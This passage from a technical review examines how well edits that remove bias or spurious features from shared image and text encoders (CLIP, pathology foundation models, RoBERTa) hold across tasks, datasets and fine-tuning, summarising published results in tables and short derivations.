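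Zhao and colleagues measured smaller losses after deleting five directions learned from labelled images. Across three models, accuracy at recognizing 52 occupations fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The share of Flickr captions for which the model ranked the matching photograph first changed by −1.6 to +0.8 points. Like P-ClArC, their method sets the deleted component to a typical value instead of zero, and without this step accuracy was another 0.3 to 1.3 points lower. But the gap between groups in how often the model predicted each occupation shrank by only 14% to 16%.

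These losses are mild compared with those on clean skin images after P-ClArC or in a correlated task after LEACE.

Han and colleagues avoid most of the loss by correcting only queries that seem related to the protected attribute. Their method briefly retrains one of CLIP's encoders for each query, then resets it. ImageNet accuracy was 70.4% with selective correction and 54.0% when they corrected every query, with almost the same skew (0.151 and 0.149, respectively). The final accuracy exceeds unedited CLIP's partly because a larger CLIP model guides the retraining. The selection step also had an easy test, since it only had to distinguish face-dataset queries from ImageNet queries. Each query took 111 to 467 milliseconds, up from 4.5.

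### Choosing the strength of an edit

A partial edit shrinks the unwanted component without deleting it. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* treats this as a trade-off between the length $\alpha$ left in the attribute subspace and the loss of similarity to the original embedding. If the original has length $a$ inside the subspace and $b$ outside it, and the edited vector has length 1, the loss is

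$$V(\alpha)=1-\alpha a-\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;b$$

For $a=0.6$ and $b=0.8$, the values are:

| Length left in the subspace | Similarity lost |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.016 |
| 0.30 | 0.057 |
| 0.15 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.200 |

Halving the component reduces similarity less than a third as much as deleting it. The paper chooses the $\alpha$ that minimizes the larger of leakage and loss of similarity. The two are equal at this value, which is about 0.13 in this example. This method avoids tuning on a task, but a given amount of leakage may not matter as much to a user as the same loss of similarity.

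Partial deletion is useful mainly when the classifier is fixed, such as a set of class prompts. A new linear probe can still use the shrunken component by giving it a larger weight. For a shared encoder, it is therefore more useful to tune how many directions are deleted completely.

To choose how many directions to delete, the user can increase the number gradually and track, on held-out images, how well a probe detects the target feature, accuracy for every combination of known cues, and performance on tasks that should not change. In the FairFace test, these checks would have favoured stopping at about five age directions, because the next five removed gender and race information but almost no more age information. If a second spurious cue becomes a problem, it needs its own edit, because deleting more directions for the first won't help.

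Users should decide how much accuracy they can accept losing before they look at the results, and the test set has to be large enough to detect that loss. At an accuracy near 68%, the margin of error is about 0.4 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so a 3-point loss is easy to detect. With 1,000 images the margin is about 3 points, and the same loss could go unnoticed unless the user compares individual predictions before and after the edit.

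## Whether one edit holds across tasks

The main argument for repairing a shared encoder is that one edit could fix every classifier that people build on it. Kauffmann and colleagues describe this as a potential benefit of removing the text maps from CLIP, though they tested the repaired encoder only on trucks. Between that kind of test and later use, four things can change:

| What changes | Example | Direct evidence |
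|---|---|---|
| The labels | One team detects fractures, another pneumonia | Yes, but mostly as averages over many labels |
| The dataset | The images come from a different source | Yes, with mixed results |
| The kind of task | Image search or generation instead of classification | Partly, because researchers often refit the edit |
| The encoder's weights | A team fine-tunes the edited encoder on its own data | Only for language models |

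### When another task needs the feature

Text that misleads a truck classifier may be the best evidence for one that recognizes shops by their signs. The encoder's provider could offer versions with and without the text maps, but each user would have to know which version their task needs.

Kauffmann and colleagues found that SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained on images alone, represented photographs of fish mainly by the people in them. On test images that all contained people, with the classes rebalanced, the accuracy of fish classifiers fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins. Many other tasks need to detect people, so deleting the features that represent them would hurt performance on those tasks. Deleting them also wouldn't add the fish features that the encoders lack.

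Even if no task needs the feature, erasing it lowers performance more when the feature is more strongly associated with the label. In the chest-tube test by He and colleagues, where the association $\beta$ was 0.77, the approximate formula given earlier gives an AUROC of 0.61 after LEACE. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, the same formula gives 0.83, and with no association, erasure does not lower the AUROC.

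TC-LEACE avoids much of this loss, but each task would need its own edit, which gives up the idea of repairing the encoder once.

### New labels for the same images

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested one erasure on many labels. They used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from embeddings of CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with 14 labels, and trained small neural networks on the edited embeddings. Average AUROC across the labels fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

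They also measured underdiagnosis, which is how often a classifier reports "no finding" for a patient who has one. The table shows how many percentage points higher this rate was than in the comparison group.

| Group and comparison | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, against 60 to 80 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60, against 60 to 80 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
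| Black patients, against white | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The age gaps shrank with both encoders. The change in the racial gap with BiomedCLIP could be chance, since its interval included zero. With BiomedCLIP, the rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the comparison group's to 3.5 points above it, so the edit created a small new disadvantage for them.

This is good evidence that one erasure can work across many labels with little loss of average performance, but weaker evidence that it reduces bias for each of them. The underdiagnosis figures come from a single label, "No Finding". There could also be a large loss on one disease that barely changes the average AUROC, as when Weber and colleagues' edit halved the share of enlarged hearts that a classifier detected. Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE on all the patients, including the test patients, so an edit fitted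 in advance might work less well. A neural network could still predict sex from the erased RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994.

### New datasets

An edit made from text prompts doesn't depend on the images, so the same edit can be tested on different datasets. When Han and colleagues used calibrated projection to remove age from CLIP ViT-B/16, the age skew of search results rose on both face datasets discussed earlier. On FACET, which contains photographs of people at work, it fell from 0.744 to 0.635. Testing only on FACET would have missed the increase on the face datasets.

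Edits fitted to one image dataset can also transfer poorly to another. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao and colleagues ranked the 512 coordinates of CLIP ViT-B/32 by how useful each was for predicting gender. The top 50 for FairFace and the top 50 for FACET shared 24 coordinates, and the top 100s shared 40. Coordinates chosen at random would share about 5 and 20. An edit that overwrites the most useful coordinates for one dataset would therefore miss many of the most useful ones for the other. The comparison doesn't include two samples from the same dataset, so some of the mismatch may be noise in the rankings.

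### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and these differences affect the embeddings. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined nine encoders in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* For most of them, a linear probe could predict with more than 90% accuracy which of five sources a patch of lung tumour came from.

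They then trained tumour classifiers on lymph-node tissue from two Dutch hospitals. When tumours were equally common in the training data from both hospitals, accuracy was above 90%. When all the training tumours came from one hospital and all the normal tissue from the other, and the test data reversed this, the classifiers did worse than guessing. Adjusting the image colours beforehand helped somewhat, but accuracy in the reversed case was still worse than guessing.

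Newer encoders have the same weakness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared how often an image's 50 nearest neighbours shared its cancer type and how often they shared its hospital. Cancer type dominated in only one encoder, Virchow2. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark built from 34 medical centres' data, and found robustness problems in all 20 encoders tested. Corrections applied after training considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but didn't eliminate it. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of this work, the encoders' features predict the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy.

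The broadest test of one correction on several diagnostic tasks gave discouraging results. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) used ComBat, a method from gene-expression research that estimates each hospital's shift and scale in the data and removes them. For each task, they tested 12 set-ups, combining six encoders with two ways of turning patches into a whole-slide prediction. In each set-up they varied the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data from none to perfect, and tested on slides with no link. They plotted balanced accuracy against the strength of the training link and used the area under the curve as the score, on a scale to 100.

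| Task | Set-ups that improved | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Metastases in lymph nodes | 9 of 12 | +1.6 |
| Type of lung cancer | 2 of 12 | −0.9 |
| Benign or malignant skin tumour | 2 of 12 | −0.9 |
| Type of breast cancer | 1 of 12 | −2.3 |

The breast-cancer losses came mostly from CONCH and KEEP, two encoders trained with text. Before the correction, they had the highest scores on that task, between 86 and 91. They lost 5.3 points on average, while the other four encoders lost 0.8. A likely explanation is that CONCH and KEEP relied little on information about the hospital in that task, so ComBat had little to correct and mainly removed useful information. On the lymph-node task, where CONCH had more room to improve, ComBat raised one of its scores by 7.8 points.

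Retraining the encoder looks more promising. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that further training raised the average PathoROB robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87, and that performance on three other collections of pathology tests also rose. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses matched scans that differ in stain or scanner, similar to the paired images recommended earlier for estimating a direction. Retraining can change how the encoder represents tissue, which a projection can't do, but some of the gain may come from the extra training itself rather than from removing the hospital signature.

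### One procedure for classification, retrieval and generation

Zhao and colleagues designed their edit, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), for several kinds of task. In every task, SPD applies P-ClArC's formula to five directions found with INLP. It replaces the mean of the clean images with the average embedding of the images whose gender or other attribute a separate classifier predicts with the least confidence.

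The comparison includes four other edits. SFID finds the 100 coordinates that best predict the attribute and replaces their values with neutral ones, and CLIP-clip drops 60 coordinates. DeAR adds a learned correction to the image embeddings, and Prompt-Debias adds learned words to the prompts. The table shows the gap in percentage points between groups when classifying 52 occupations in FACET, and the skew of the top 100 search results for gender-neutral captions. XVLM is another model that embeds images and text.

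| Edit | Gap, CLIP ResNet-50 | Gap, CLIP ViT-B/32 | Gap, XVLM | Skew, CLIP ResNet-50 | Skew, CLIP ViT-B/32 | Skew, XVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.08 | 11.60 | 11.72 | 0.188 | 0.172 | 0.236 |
| DeAR | 10.04 | 10.37 | 11.26 | 0.182 | 0.139 | 0.207 |
| CLIP-clip | 10.09 | 10.80 | 9.98 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| Prompt-Debias | 10.37 | 10.56 | 10.35 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.236 |
| SFID | 9.63 | 10.15 | 9.91 | 0.141 | 0.074 | 0.203 |
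| SPD | 9.55 | 9.94 | 9.85 | 0.118 | 0.070 | 0.186 |

SPD has the lowest value in every column, but its lead over SFID in classification is at most 0.21 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. It reduced the skew in retrieval by 21% to 59%, far more than it reduced the gap in classification. (The paper defines the classification gap by how often the model predicts each occupation for each group. With 52 occupations that average can't exceed 3.8 points, so the figures probably compare accuracy within each occupation.)

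Zhao and colleagues tested SPD on image generation with Stable Diffusion XL and CoDi, using 83 occupations and ten pictures per prompt. When the prompt specified a gender, SPD reduced the share of pictures with the wrong gender from 2.4% to 0.8% in Stable Diffusion XL and from 5.5% to 2.5% in CoDi. When the prompt was neutral, the more common gender's average share fell from 83.3% to 78.7% in Stable Diffusion XL and from 84.9% to 81.2% in CoDi. Choosing gender at random would give a share of about 62%, because ten pictures rarely split evenly, so about four-fifths of the imbalance beyond chance remained.

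An edit that reduces bias in some kinds of task can fail in another. DeAR reduced bias in both classification and retrieval, but with Stable Diffusion XL it produced the wrong gender in 44.6% of pictures.

The generators also have their own encoders, so the edit had to be fitted again for them. These tests show that the procedure works on several kinds of task, but they don't show that a single edited encoder works for all of them. The earlier generation test of calibrated projection has the same limitation, because it used a new matrix. The best encoder to edit can also differ between models. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026), editing the text encoder worked better for CLIP ViT-B/16, while editing the image encoder worked better for a high-resolution ViT-L/14. Editing both gave a result in between.

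### Early tests with language models

Researchers studying language models were the first to test whether a correction survives fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on one dataset with a penalty or an adversary that discouraged bias. They then discarded the classifier and fine-tuned the encoder on another dataset without correction.

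The first three rows of the table give accuracy on harmless text that biased classifiers tend to flag. The last row gives the difference in F1 score between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them, so lower is better.

| Final task and test | No earlier training | Earlier training, uncorrected | Earlier training, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (Stormfront), news sentences that name a social group | 73.1% | 77.0% | 81.2% |
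| Hate speech (Gab), same sentences | 72.1% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Toxic tweets, tweets in African American English | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

The correction carried over in all four cases, measured against the same earlier training without the correction. For pronouns, however, the earlier training added more bias than the correction removed. Correcting one encoder for two or three biases at once worked for some combinations of datasets but not others.

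Freezing the corrected encoder led to more bias than fine-tuning it in two of three tests. On the tweets in African American English, accuracy was 64.8% with a frozen encoder and 81.2% with fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder is less flexible and makes the classifier more likely to rely on simple, spurious cues. They didn't compare it with a frozen encoder that had no correction, so the result doesn't show that the correction fails when the encoder is frozen.

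Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, used a projection to remove a gender subspace from RoBERTa's word embeddings, then fine-tuned the model to predict occupations from online biographies. The projection reduced the bias they measured before fine-tuning but left the final classifier's bias almost unchanged. The classifier still recognized surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he". Even when they made the edit 50 times as strong, its biases across occupations correlated at 0.96 with those of the unedited model.

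In a regression, the classifier's gender bias was more closely tied to the fine-tuning data than to the original model's bias. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in how well the classifier recognized women relative to men. Changing the original model's bias by as much as the projection did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the same measure.

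The two studies are compatible because they tested different interventions. Jin and colleagues trained the whole encoder against the bias while it learned a related task. Steed and colleagues edited only the word embeddings at the model's input, and fine-tuning could then adjust every later layer.

### How fine-tuning can restore a feature

Projecting a direction out of the final embedding leaves the earlier layers as they were, so the feature is still available there. Let $h$ be the activations of an earlier layer, $W$ the weights that turn them into the embedding, $P$ the projection and $w$ the weights of the new classifier. The score is $s=w^\top PWh$. With squared error, a step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes $W$ by

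$$\Delta W=\eta\,Pw\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-s)\,h\bigr]^\top$$

The average shows which parts of $h$ would help reduce the remaining error. If the background still predicts the label, it is one of those parts, and $W$ starts to encode it along the direction $Pw$. The projection doesn't remove that direction, so the background feature returns even with $P$ in place.

In the two-axis example, let $h$ hold bird type (±0.5) and background (±0.8). At first $W$ passes both on unchanged, $P$ deletes the background and the classifier reads bird type. The label is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. If 95% of birds appear on their usual background, the average is (0.25, 0.36). After one step with $\eta=1$, the classifier reads

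$$1.25\times\text{bird type}+0.36\times\text{background}$$

Before fine-tuning, a waterbird scored 0.5 on both water and land. After fine-tuning, it scores 0.91 on water and 0.34 on land. If the fine-tuning data had balanced backgrounds, the 0.36 would be zero and the background's effect wouldn't return.

Real data is harder to balance. Steed and colleagues equalized the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but the final classifier's biases hardly changed. They had already deleted the pronouns, so the classifier must have been using other words correlated with gender.

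*GRADIEND* (2025) changes a language model's weights to reduce a social bias. Its ablation combined this edit with fine-tuning on a small pronoun-resolution task. GPT-2 lost the edit's benefit when it was fine-tuned afterward, but DistilBERT kept it. In most of the other models, fine-tuning alone reduced the bias and the edit added little, so those results are weaker evidence on whether an edit survives fine-tuning.

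There seems to be no comparable published test for image encoders. Askari and Golnari kept their encoders frozen and left fine-tuned models to future work. A team that fine-tunes an edited image encoder should therefore test for the feature again afterwards. *GRADIEND* notes that applying the edit last stops fine-tuning from overwriting the edit, but then every team has to make the edit for itself.
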